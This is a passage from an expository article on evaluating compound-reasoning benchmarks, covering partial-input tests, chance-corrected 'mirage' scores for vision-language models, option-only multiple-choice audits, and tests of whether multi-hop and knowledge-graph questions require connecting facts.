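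Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the accuracy of direct models rose from almost zero to roughly 80%. In a second dataset, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random table, so virtually no two sequences were equivalent. On this dataset, direct models scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six functions. They still got at least 90% right when a familiar sequence came with a new string, so a test that varied only the strings would have missed the failure.

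The result also depends on catching weak equivalences. Pruthi and colleagues normally linked two sequences if they agreed on at least 1% of strings. With no linked sequences shared between training and test, direct models scored 4%. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, the models scored 84%, although training and test still shared no sequences linked at that threshold. Someone who checked only for near-duplicates would have concluded that the models could combine functions in new ways.

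Step-by-step models did much better and were nearly perfect on new sequences of a familiar length in both datasets. But with the string functions, they often wrote a wrong intermediate output and then a correct final one, so their accuracy on final answers was higher than their accuracy on the whole chain. The two accuracies were identical with the letter tables, which had no equivalences.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that equivalences encourage models to take shortcuts instead of following the steps. Another possible explanation is that some functions remove earlier errors by accident. A function that keeps only vowels deletes any wrong consonant from the previous step, so an ordinary mistake can disappear by the end. A letter table never deletes anything, so the mistake would remain. The second dataset removes both the equivalences and these accidental corrections, so comparing the datasets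 can't separate the two explanations. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several ways to reach a right answer without sound reasoning, including errors that happen to cancel out. Either way, grading only the final answer gives full credit for a faulty chain.

Final answers do carry some information about the steps. On science questions with images, *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) found that chains ending in a correct answer consistently had higher-quality steps. But this is a tendency across many questions, so a correct answer to one question doesn't guarantee that the steps behind it were correct. A model could wrongly name Percy Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein* and still correctly give Mary Wollstonecraft as the author's mother. Such cases are easy to count on the multi-hop benchmarks that supply the correct answer to each hop,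 as some do.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should assess a model's intermediate steps. This is useful for finding faulty chains, but correct steps don't prove that the model used them to reach its answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that a written explanation may not represent the computation behind it.

### What to report

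A single accuracy figure also mixes items that need different parts. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) describes this problem in tests of video understanding, where some questions need no video, some need a single frame and others need the whole clip. It recommends separating these kinds of item. For any compound benchmark, a useful report would state:

- the parts of the question, and the number of separating items for each;
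- accuracy on those items, next to ordinary accuracy and the scores for guessing and for always giving the most common answer;
- paired accuracy, if there are pairs, with accuracy on the same items taken singly;
- accuracy with each part removed, which for images gives the mirage score, a model's accuracy without the image divided by its accuracy with it;
- how often a correct final answer follows a wrong step, if the model writes steps;
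- a 95% interval for each score, and the number of independent items, pairs or scenes behind it;
- the number of separate training runs, if the claim is about a training method and not one particular model.

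## First test: remove a part and see whether the answer survives

The easiest way to find out whether a question can be answered without one of its parts is to remove that part and ask again. This partial-input test requires no new questions, so a tester can run it on almost any existing benchmark. The tester has to decide which part to remove, how to remove it, which solver to test and what score counts as chance.

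Each part needs to be removed in a separate run. When a question combines an image and text, for example, a low score without the image is no evidence that the model needs the text. In natural language inference, researchers usually remove the premise. In multiple-choice questions, they can remove the stem and leave only the options. For HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions, researchers have given models one paragraph at a time.

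The simplest test is to leave the image out, but some models can't run without one. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave these models a plain grey image and the others only the text. But a grey image still carries information. If the question is "Is there a dog in the picture?", a model that uses the image can answer "no" because the grey image contains no dog.

### Choosing the solver

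The solver can be an existing model or a new one that learns from the reduced input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* describes the procedure for a new one, which is to remove the part from every training and test item, train a model from scratch on what remains, and test it. The 2018 studies of language inference used this procedure. On SNLI, a large inference dataset with three labels, the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI with a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the same classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

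Training a solver is the stronger test of the data, because a trained solver can find patterns that no person would notice. It requires training data from the same source. If the benchmark has none, the tester can train on nine tenths of the items and test on the rest.

Testing a solver on partial questions does not show what a model does when it has the whole question, whether the solver is newly trained or an existing model. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A newly trained solver is a different model from the one under study, so its success does not show how that model works. An existing model may never have been given an input with a part missing, so its answers may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the way it normally works.

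An existing model can also refuse to answer. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, found that gpt-5-nano gave no readable choice on 10.3% of questions with the image and 67.5% without it. For two other models, the rates without the image were 20.5% and 1.1%. Refusals need to be reported in a separate column because counting them as wrong answers can hide a shortcut. If a model attempts 40% of four-option questions and gets half of those right, it scores 20% overall, which is below the 25% expected by chance, even though it scored twice the chance rate on the questions it attempted.

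### What counts as chance

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On one, which concerns the effect of adding an adjective to a sentence, the model scored 85.3%. Always giving the most common label scores exactly the same, so this result is not evidence of a shortcut. On another dataset the model scored 86.6%, which is evidence of a shortcut because the most common label gets only 65.4% there, and the best published system with access to both sentences got 80.6%.

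For multiple-choice questions, people usually calculate chance accuracy as one divided by the number of options. This baseline is too low if the correct answers are unevenly distributed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that many of the scores that survived removing the images came from models that always gave the same answer, which happened to match a frequent label. It is safer to compare scores with random guessing or always choosing the most common answer, whichever scores higher.

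### Six benchmarks without their images

*MIRAGE* applies the test to four leading models of late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of its six benchmarks are general. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with images, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos. The other three cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and expert medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM). Each model answered every benchmark twice, once with the images or video and once without. The prompt stayed the same, so it still referred to the images or video when they were missing.

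The models' mirage scores averaged 70–80% over the six benchmarks, meaning they kept that share of their accuracy without the images. Each benchmark's average over the models ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range, according to the paper.

Some of this may come from familiarity with the tests. Every prompt named the benchmark, and in a separate check, naming it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name could help only if the model had learned something about the benchmark in training, whether its general style or the actual questions.

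Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They removed all the images. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

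This is very strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away answers. It is weaker evidence about the models and radiologists that the small model outscored. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could learn the benchmark's patterns, such as which kinds of option tend to be correct. A radiologist reading the X-ray has no reason to know these patterns.

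In a further experiment, the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this notice in 23, lower in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two ways of working, and that when it behaves as if it had an image, it uses hidden patterns that it misses when guessing deliberately. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because it tested only one model and the added sentences also asked the model to write out its reasons. Being told that the image is missing may simply make a model more cautious.

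Either way, benchmark makers can miss some questions that don't need the image when they ask a model to guess, as they often do to find such questions. A tester should try both prompts and keep the higher score, since either one proves that the answers can be found without the image.

### Correcting the mirage score for chance

The mirage score takes no account of lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions without the image and 50% with it, which gives a mirage score of 80%. Random guessing would have scored 25% in either condition, so the image-free score is only 15 points above chance and the full score 25 points above it. The corrected figure is

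(40 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 60%.

The formula follows from a simple model in which a solver knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c)/(1 − c). Here the solver knows 20% of the answers without the image and 33% with it, a ratio of 60%. Real solvers can also use partial knowledge to rule out some options, so the corrected score is an approximation too.

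*MIRAGE* gives enough detail to calculate the correction for three models on three benchmarks. The table assumes four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks, as the paper describes.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
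| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

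The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, which is still high for models that cannot see the pictures. But no single model got half of any benchmark right without images. The three quarters of questions that at least one of the three models got right include every lucky guess by any of them.

These figures also don't fully match the paper's summary. According to the summary, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark, which would put every mirage score above 50%. Two of Gemini-3-Pro's scores are below 50%. The two medical benchmarks in the table also average no higher than MMMU-Pro. The image-free counts come from the paper's description of its filtering method, so they may be from a separate run, and they don't include Claude Opus 4.5. I trust the broad finding more than the exact range of 70–80%.

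The correction matters most for yes/no questions such as those in VQA-RAD. If a model gets 75% of them right with the image and guesses at random without it, its mirage score is 67%.

Ratios can also hide how much accuracy a model loses. *KMMMU* (2026) reports that removing the images from its Korean benchmark of specialist questions lowered Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5-Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. Both models have a mirage score of about 45%, although Gemini-3-Flash lost about 25 points and GPT-5-Mini about 12. The chance-corrected score can be unstable when accuracy with the image is close to chance, because it then divides by a very small number. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of questions about traffic videos, avoids division by reporting how far accuracy without the video exceeds chance. If a paper publishes both accuracies and the chance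 level, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Even a corrected score of 60% doesn't mean the model gets 60% of its knowledge from the text when it has the image, since it may still be using the image.

### Results on later models

Newer models give very different results on different benchmarks. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models on 960 questions from ten image benchmarks, with each question reduced to the correct option and one wrong one. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them, and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5% and 55.2%. Their mirage scores are 61% and 59%, but correcting for the 50% expected from guessing lowers these to 11% and 12%. The highest image-free score among the 20 models was GPT-4.1's 59.6%.

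This doesn't show that newer models have stopped taking shortcuts. Kang and colleagues used different benchmarks from *MIRAGE*, and several of theirs come from projects designed to test fine visual detail. Cutting the options to two also removes some clues, because neither option can be the odd one out.

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found much more leakage in older benchmarks that are still widely used. They gave five fairly small models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Average accuracy reached 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, presents a new benchmark on which six open models scored only about 1–9% without the image. These scores evidently depend far more on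 the benchmark than on the age of the model.

Recent models still answer when they shouldn't. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, questions with the right image, an unrelated image or a black one. The image was unusable in three quarters of the cases, and the models answered between about 76% and 100% of those. These rates count any answer, right or wrong, so they can't be compared with accuracy measured without images.

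### Finding the questions that leak

A benchmark's overall score doesn't identify which questions a model can answer without the removed part. A single correct answer is poor evidence that the model can answer that question without the part, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

Degtiarev and colleagues measured how much this matters on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions whose makers had already removed those that text-only models could solve. On 303 questions, or 20.2%, three models did exactly as well on average without the image as with it. To estimate how many such ties chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the image-free results among the questions 999 times and found ties on 17.0% of questions on average. The observed share is 3.2 percentage points higher, a difference of about 48 questions, and none of the shuffles reached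 20.2%.

Of the 303 questions, all three models got 164 wrong both with and without the image, which suggests that those questions are more likely to be hard or faulty than answerable without the image. All three models were right without the image on only 26. The excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where a model could plausibly use information from its training, and it was absent for questions about the general content of a picture.

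The method failed on yes/no questions. Degtiarev and colleagues ranked the items of HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about images, by how much the image helped. The ranking did not separate the questions designed to depend on the image from those it only supplements.

Repeated sampling helps reduce the effect of luck. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight answers to every question from each of their five models. But a model that always picks the first option will get the same questions right all eight times, so the tester should also shuffle the options between samples.

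### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice questions allow a harsher version of the test, in which the model sees the options but not the question. Models often score far above chance this way, and researchers have usually concluded that such benchmarks are flawed.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, argue that this conclusion is too hasty, because a model can succeed without seeing the question in two ways. In one of their examples, the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might rely on a giveaway and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other items are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

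BenchMarker, an auditing tool, is meant to distinguish using a shortcut from inferring the missing question from the answer options. Three language models are given only the options. They reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models chose the correct answer but guessed the wrong question.

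Counting every correct answer from the options alone would flag 83% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, but BenchMarker flags only 6%. It flags 31% of HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a text, and 12% of MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

Balepur and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human ones on 271 questions. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with people 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time. That level of agreement is good enough to compare whole benchmarks, but not to delete individual questions without a person checking them.

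A model may also guess a question correctly because it remembers it. BenchMarker's search for leaked items found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. A model that has seen one of them may recognise the four options and recall the question, which the tool would then record as a sound inference. The 6% could therefore be too low.

Whether a sound inference is harmless also depends on the purpose of the test. It probably is harmless if the purpose is to find out whether a model can reason about recycling. But the item fails as a test of whether the model reads the question, even if the inference is sound, because a solver that sees only the options would still answer "soda can" if the question asked which of the four things people drink from, or which belongs in a car engine.

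The flagged questions don't seem to inflate scores much. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on flagged questions and 77% on the rest, and removing the flagged questions didn't change the models' ranking. A usable giveaway should make a question easier, so either these models seldom use the giveaways when they have the full question, or the tool also flags many questions that are odd in other ways.

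### What success and failure can prove

The main objection to the partial-input test is that people read too much into a high score, which shows only that a model could ignore the missing part. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the test to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if the context is removed, but may still learn to do the task properly when given the full examples.

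On their 300 edited test items from SNLI, RoBERTa gave the new correct answer 73% of the time, while a much simpler model that treats a text as a bag of words and short phrases did so 16% of the time. Both were trained on the same data with both sentences available, so the giveaways in the data can't have determined which model would follow them. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose items that at least one of two cruder solvers, including the bag-of-words model, had answered correctly before the edit.

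The objection is right about what the test can prove, but it doesn't show that models generally use every part. Elazar and colleagues studied ten datasets covering four tasks and replaced a part with one from another item instead of removing it. Some models relied on the unchanged part alone, and how much they relied on it depended mainly on the data.

People also read too much into low partial-input scores. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* shows how a dataset can pass every partial-input test and still be trivial to solve. In the paper's constructed dataset, each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis contains another, and the pair reveals the label.

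| Word in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a solver that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than chance. A solver that sees both can get every item right from the premise word and the hypothesis word alone, without understanding either sentence.

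Real data contain weaker patterns of the same kind, which is why adding just the premise's last noun helped the hypothesis-only model on SNLI. Given only the hypothesis that a young boy is crying, the model wrongly answered "entailment". When the noun "camera" was added, it correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

This makes it risky to call a benchmark clean because one solver failed. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) concludes that its questions, which are about long recordings from a wearer's point of view, leak very little. It gave a text-only model with 8 billion parameters the questions and options for one of the people recorded, and the model scored 23.8% on 1,017 four-option questions. But that model had not been trained on questions from this benchmark, whereas the much smaller model that beat the radiologists had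 100,000 questions to learn from.

If a solver scores low with a part removed, the tester can check further for shortcuts. One way is to train a solver on the reduced questions. Another is to restore a small piece of the missing part that should be useless by itself, such as one noun from the premise or a few blurred patches of the image, and see whether accuracy jumps. No set of such checks can rule out every shortcut, because a pattern can lie in any combination of the parts.

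## Second test: check whether the facts have to be connected

Removing one fact at a time can miss a model that uses every fact in a chain but never connects them. Suppose a model must name the country that became independent in the year the cold war began, and identify the two passages that support its answer. One passage dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. If no other passage mentions the cold war or a country becoming independent, the model can find each passage by topic alone. Removing either passage spoils its output, so the model would pass a removal test even though it never compared the years. It would still have answered "India" if the first passage had given 1950.

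### Reading one paragraph at a time

Early evidence of this problem came from HotpotQA, which supplies ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each two-hop question. Two contain the facts the question is about. The other eight are distractors, which a search program chose because their wording resembles the question. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so nothing in one paragraph can affect how it reads another. For each paragraph, the model produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

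This model scored 67.1 F1, at a time when the best published models scored just under 70. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. If P is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For example, if the correct answer is "pygmy chimpanzee" and the model gives "African pygmy chimpanzee", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 80%. A model's score on a test is its average F1 over all the questions.

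One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, the bridge entity, and another gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a solver can find the answer there and ignore the reserve.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions with a bridge entity by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak. These questions usually asked for a specific type of thing, such as an actress with a government position, and only one paragraph fitted. Another 26 contained redundant facts. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder was an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a solver can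 ignore the rest. Better distractors could repair the 35 questions but not these 26, because a solver could still answer them from part of the question. Of the remaining 12, eight were single-hop questions and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

People can also answer many bridge questions without connecting the facts. Graduate students scored 82.1 F1 on 200 of these questions without seeing the paragraph that leads to the one containing the answer. Another group, who had all ten paragraphs, scored 87.4. The five-point gap is surprisingly small if about a quarter of bridge questions need both paragraphs. Some readers may have already known the answer, or guessed between the two or three names of the right type.

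The one-paragraph model scored close to chance on questions that compare two things using a fact about each, such as which of two writers was born first. HotpotQA's weakness was therefore mainly in its chain questions, which are meant to require finding one fact in order to look up the next.

Min and colleagues also tried to strengthen the distractors by choosing paragraphs that had misled their own model. The model's score fell to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after it was trained on questions with these kinds of distractors. A drop in one model's score is therefore poor evidence that a repaired question needs both hops.

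### Testing a particular model

The one-paragraph model's success doesn't show whether a model that reads all ten paragraphs together connects the facts. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), the source of the cold war example, introduces a test for any model that gives a confidence score with its answers. For a question that depends on two facts, the test works as follows.

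1. Ask the question with the first fact removed and all the other text in place. Record the answer and the model's confidence in it.
2. Restore the first fact, remove the second and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer had the higher confidence. The model never had both facts at once, so it can't have produced this answer by connecting them in the text.
4. Score the answer, but give no more credit than the model earned on the original question. This prevents a lucky guess here from counting when the model normally gets the question wrong.
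5. Average over all the questions to get the disconnected score, and subtract it from the model's ordinary score. The difference is the part of the score that the test attributes to connecting facts.

Step 3 matters because the tester must not choose the better answer with hindsight. A model that isn't shown the fact containing the answer may confidently name something else, and it then gets no credit even if it answered correctly when shown that fact.

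With more than two facts, the tester repeats the procedure for every way of dividing them into two groups and keeps the best score. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n facts, so three facts have three divisions and four facts have seven. The tester has to try them all because a model might connect the first two facts but treat the third separately, and only the division that isolates the third fact would reveal the missing connection.

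Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, on HotpotQA and then ran the test on it. Its ordinary score was 71.9 F1, but by the test's measure only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler and older kind of network had an ordinary score of 60.2 and got roughly the same number of points from connecting facts. Almost all of XLNet's apparent improvement over the older network therefore came from answering without connecting facts.

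Because partial inputs were unfamiliar to the models, Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test after briefly training them on 1% and then 5% of the reduced questions. The results hardly changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its disconnected score almost equalled its ordinary score, as expected for a model that cannot connect paragraphs.

Even so, the 54.4 points in XLNet's disconnected score are better read as points it could have earned without connecting the facts, since it may not have earned them that way. A model might connect two facts when it has both but use a cruder method when one is missing, such as guessing on HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises a model that remembers the missing fact and correctly connects it to the one in the text. This is a bigger concern for current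 models, which remember far more than a model from 2019.

### Asking whether the facts are enough

A model that handles each fact separately won't necessarily detect when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this to design a test, automatically turning each two-fact question into three versions, one with both facts and two with one fact missing. They also removed an irrelevant paragraph from the complete version so that length wouldn't reveal which version was complete. The model has to judge whether each version contains enough information to answer the question. It gets credit for its answer only if all three judgements are right, so a model that always judges the text sufficient scores zero.

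To measure how much this helped, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet specifically to do well without connecting facts. It scored 59.8 F1 on the original data and 40.7 on the altered data, a drop of about a third. Much of the remaining score was still possible because a model can sometimes check for each fact separately, for instance by looking for any mention of the cold war and then for any mention of independence.

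Scores could also have fallen because getting three judgements right is harder than getting one. To test this, the researchers made three versions of each question, each with both facts intact and only a random irrelevant paragraph removed. Requiring correct answers to all three barely lowered the score. They also had people look for distractors that could replace a missing fact, which would make the "insufficient" label wrong. Only 2 of 115 questions had one.

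### Counting missing links in knowledge graphs

With written text, it is hard to prove that no other sentence supplies a missing fact. Knowledge graphs avoid this problem because they store each fact as a link between two entities. One link might connect the baseball player Aaron Judge to his team, the Yankees, and another might connect the Yankees to the United States, where they are based. The query "Where is Aaron Judge's team located?" has two steps, one for each link.

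Real graphs are missing many links. In Freebase, a large public graph, only 25% of more than 3 million people have a recorded nationality and 6% have information about their parents, according to figures cited in *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025). If the link from Judge to the Yankees is missing, a program that only follows stored links can't answer the query. Researchers therefore train models to predict the missing links.

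To test these models, benchmark makers hide some of a graph's links and ask queries whose answers depend on at least one hidden link. They know which links they hid, so they can count how many a solver has to predict. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports this count for two widely used benchmarks. Where several routes lead to the same answer, the count uses the one with the fewest hidden links. The table gives the results for FB15k237, which comes from Freebase.

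| Type of query | One link to predict | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps in a row | 98.1% | 1.9% | – |
| Three steps in a row | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Two conditions on one answer | 96.0% | 4.0% | – |
| Three conditions on one answer | 91.6% | 8.2% | 0.2% |

Probability explains most of this. If a benchmark hides 5% of its links at random, a two-step route has a 9.5% chance of missing exactly one link and a 0.25% chance of missing both, so about 97% of the routes with a gap need only one prediction. If half the links were missing, a third of the routes with a gap would need two predictions. Gregucci and colleagues argue that the share of hidden links is arbitrary, because the benchmarks took it from tests of single-link prediction. The gaps in Freebase suggest that the share is also far too low for some kinds of fact.

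The count shows that these benchmarks barely test whether a model can base one prediction on another. It doesn't show that models skip a step, because a query that needs only one prediction still has another step, in which the solver has to look up or remember the link that isn't hidden.

Models do much worse when all the links a query needs are missing than when only one is. The usual score is mean reciprocal rank, which gives a correct answer 100 points if the model ranks it first, 50 if second, 10 if tenth and so on, then averages the points. On two-step queries in FB15k237, a leading method called QTO scored 16.7 when one link was missing and 4.0 when both were. Its overall score was 16.6, so the weakness didn't show in the average. On queries with three conditions in the other benchmark, NELL995, QTO scored 60.0 when one link was missing and 2.4 when all three were. Queries with every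 link missing are rare in the original benchmarks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other methods showed the same large drop.

Gregucci and colleagues then built new benchmarks with equal numbers of queries at each level of difficulty. For three-step queries, for example, they sampled 10,000 answers that need one prediction, 10,000 that need two and 10,000 that need three. QTO's score on three-condition queries fell from 54.6 on FB15k237 to 10.1 on the new version. The new queries are probably harder in ways beyond the different mix. On two-step queries, QTO's old scores of 16.7 and 4.0 average about 10, but it scored 4.9 on the new benchmark.

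### Leaving out the starting point

The balanced benchmarks also allow a comparison with a method that ignores part of the query by design. In *Counting Still Counts*, Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025) tested query relaxation, which requires no training. For the Aaron Judge query, it replaces Judge with "anyone" and ranks locations by the number of stored routes that lead to them from any player through a team. If two locations tie, the method drops the first step and counts everything located in each. If they still tie, the one with more incoming links of any kind ranks higher. The ranking would be the same for every baseball player.

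On three-step queries in the balanced version of FB15k237, query relaxation scored 3.9 and the five trained methods scored between 2.4 and 4.0, so having the starting entity gave the trained methods almost no advantage. They did better on other kinds of query. In a third benchmark, where the hidden links are later events, relaxation scored 1.0 on queries with three conditions, while the best trained method scored 26.5.

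Brunink and colleagues conclude that trained methods don't consistently outperform relaxation. This is strictly true, but QTO scored higher than relaxation in 20 of their 21 comparisons and lost the other by only 0.2 points. The trained methods also weren't simply reproducing the counts, because their top-ranked answers on complex queries overlapped little with those of relaxation. The comparison raises the most doubt about the trained methods on long chains, where every method scores so low that it is hard to tell whether any of them uses the starting point well.

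### Four-hop questions with the steps marked

Language models can write out their reasoning steps, so a benchmark that includes the correct answer to each step can show where a model goes wrong. Gu, Tong and colleagues released one, OmanicBench, in March 2026 with their paper *Omanic*. Reviewers spent about 300 hours checking its 967 four-hop questions. Each question combines general knowledge with at least one step of arithmetic or counting, and comes with four sub-questions and their answers.

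One question asks for a political party in the country of the author of *Candida*. The party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, and that number is how many different three-member committees seven people can form. The steps are:

1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw's country of citizenship is Ireland.
3. Seven people can form 35 different three-member committees.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

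Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the highest multiple-choice score, 73.1%, when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 55.4% when it answered directly. GPT-5.4 scored 70.8% with written reasoning and 49.2% without it. The fourth sub-question was the hardest for every model. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 got each of the first three right at least 92% of the time, but the fourth only 79.6% of the time.

Most of the errors on the fourth and last step did not come from earlier mistakes. Averaged over the models answering directly, the error rate on that step was 33.0% when they had to build on their own earlier answers and 28.3% when the researchers supplied the correct ones. The step is therefore difficult in itself, and earlier mistakes add about five percentage points.

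Gu and colleagues also looked at questions where a model had correctly answered all four sub-questions separately. Models got only about 60% of these questions right when answering directly, and writing out the reasoning added about 22 points. Models can apparently know the facts but fail to connect them, particularly when they recall a whole chain from memory without writing any steps. The 60% may slightly understate their ability to connect facts, since some correct sub-question answers will have been lucky guesses among four options.

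The multiple-choice format lets a solver skip some of the steps. The options for the full question are those of its last sub-question. In the *Candida* example all four are Irish parties, so a solver doesn't need to know who wrote the play or where the author was from. It needs only the number of committees and the year each party was founded. When models had to answer without options, the highest exact-match score was 36.0%. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the missing options don't account for the whole gap between this score and the multiple-choice scores. Still, a correct choice on OmanicBench is weak evidence that the model used all four steps.

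### Deleting the evidence for each hop

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether current models need the evidence for every hop. The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly with the full text, deleted the evidence for one hop at a time and asked again. The necessity rate is the share of these deletions after which the model no longer gave the right answer, averaged so that long chains don't count for more than short ones. As a control, the researchers deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. The table gives the averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

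| Benchmark | Necessity rate | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy with irrelevant text deleted | Accuracy with one hop's evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

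The last two benchmarks contain false chains that lead to wrong answers. They have higher necessity rates, but the models still gave the right answer after more than half of the deletions.

The 16.6% necessity rate for HotpotQA is too low for disconnected reasoning alone to explain. If the answer to a two-hop question is a name, one of the two deletions should remove the text that contains it. A model that relied only on the text would then fail after that deletion, even if it never connected the facts, so its necessity rate would be at least about 50%. The models must often have found the answer some other way. They most likely remembered it, although a model can also guess a yes-or-no answer, and the name may appear elsewhere in the text.

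Tao and colleagues therefore rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names. They rewrote the evidence, split some facts into several pieces, and added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, displayed at Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, displayed at West Museum. Answering where the son's manuscript is displayed now requires working out who wrote which one, because the evidence mentions two museums.

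The average necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with the full text fell from 86–89% to 69–84%. The models could therefore still answer most of the questions, but very rarely without the evidence for every hop. Deleting irrelevant text had little effect, and about 90% or more of correct answers stayed correct.

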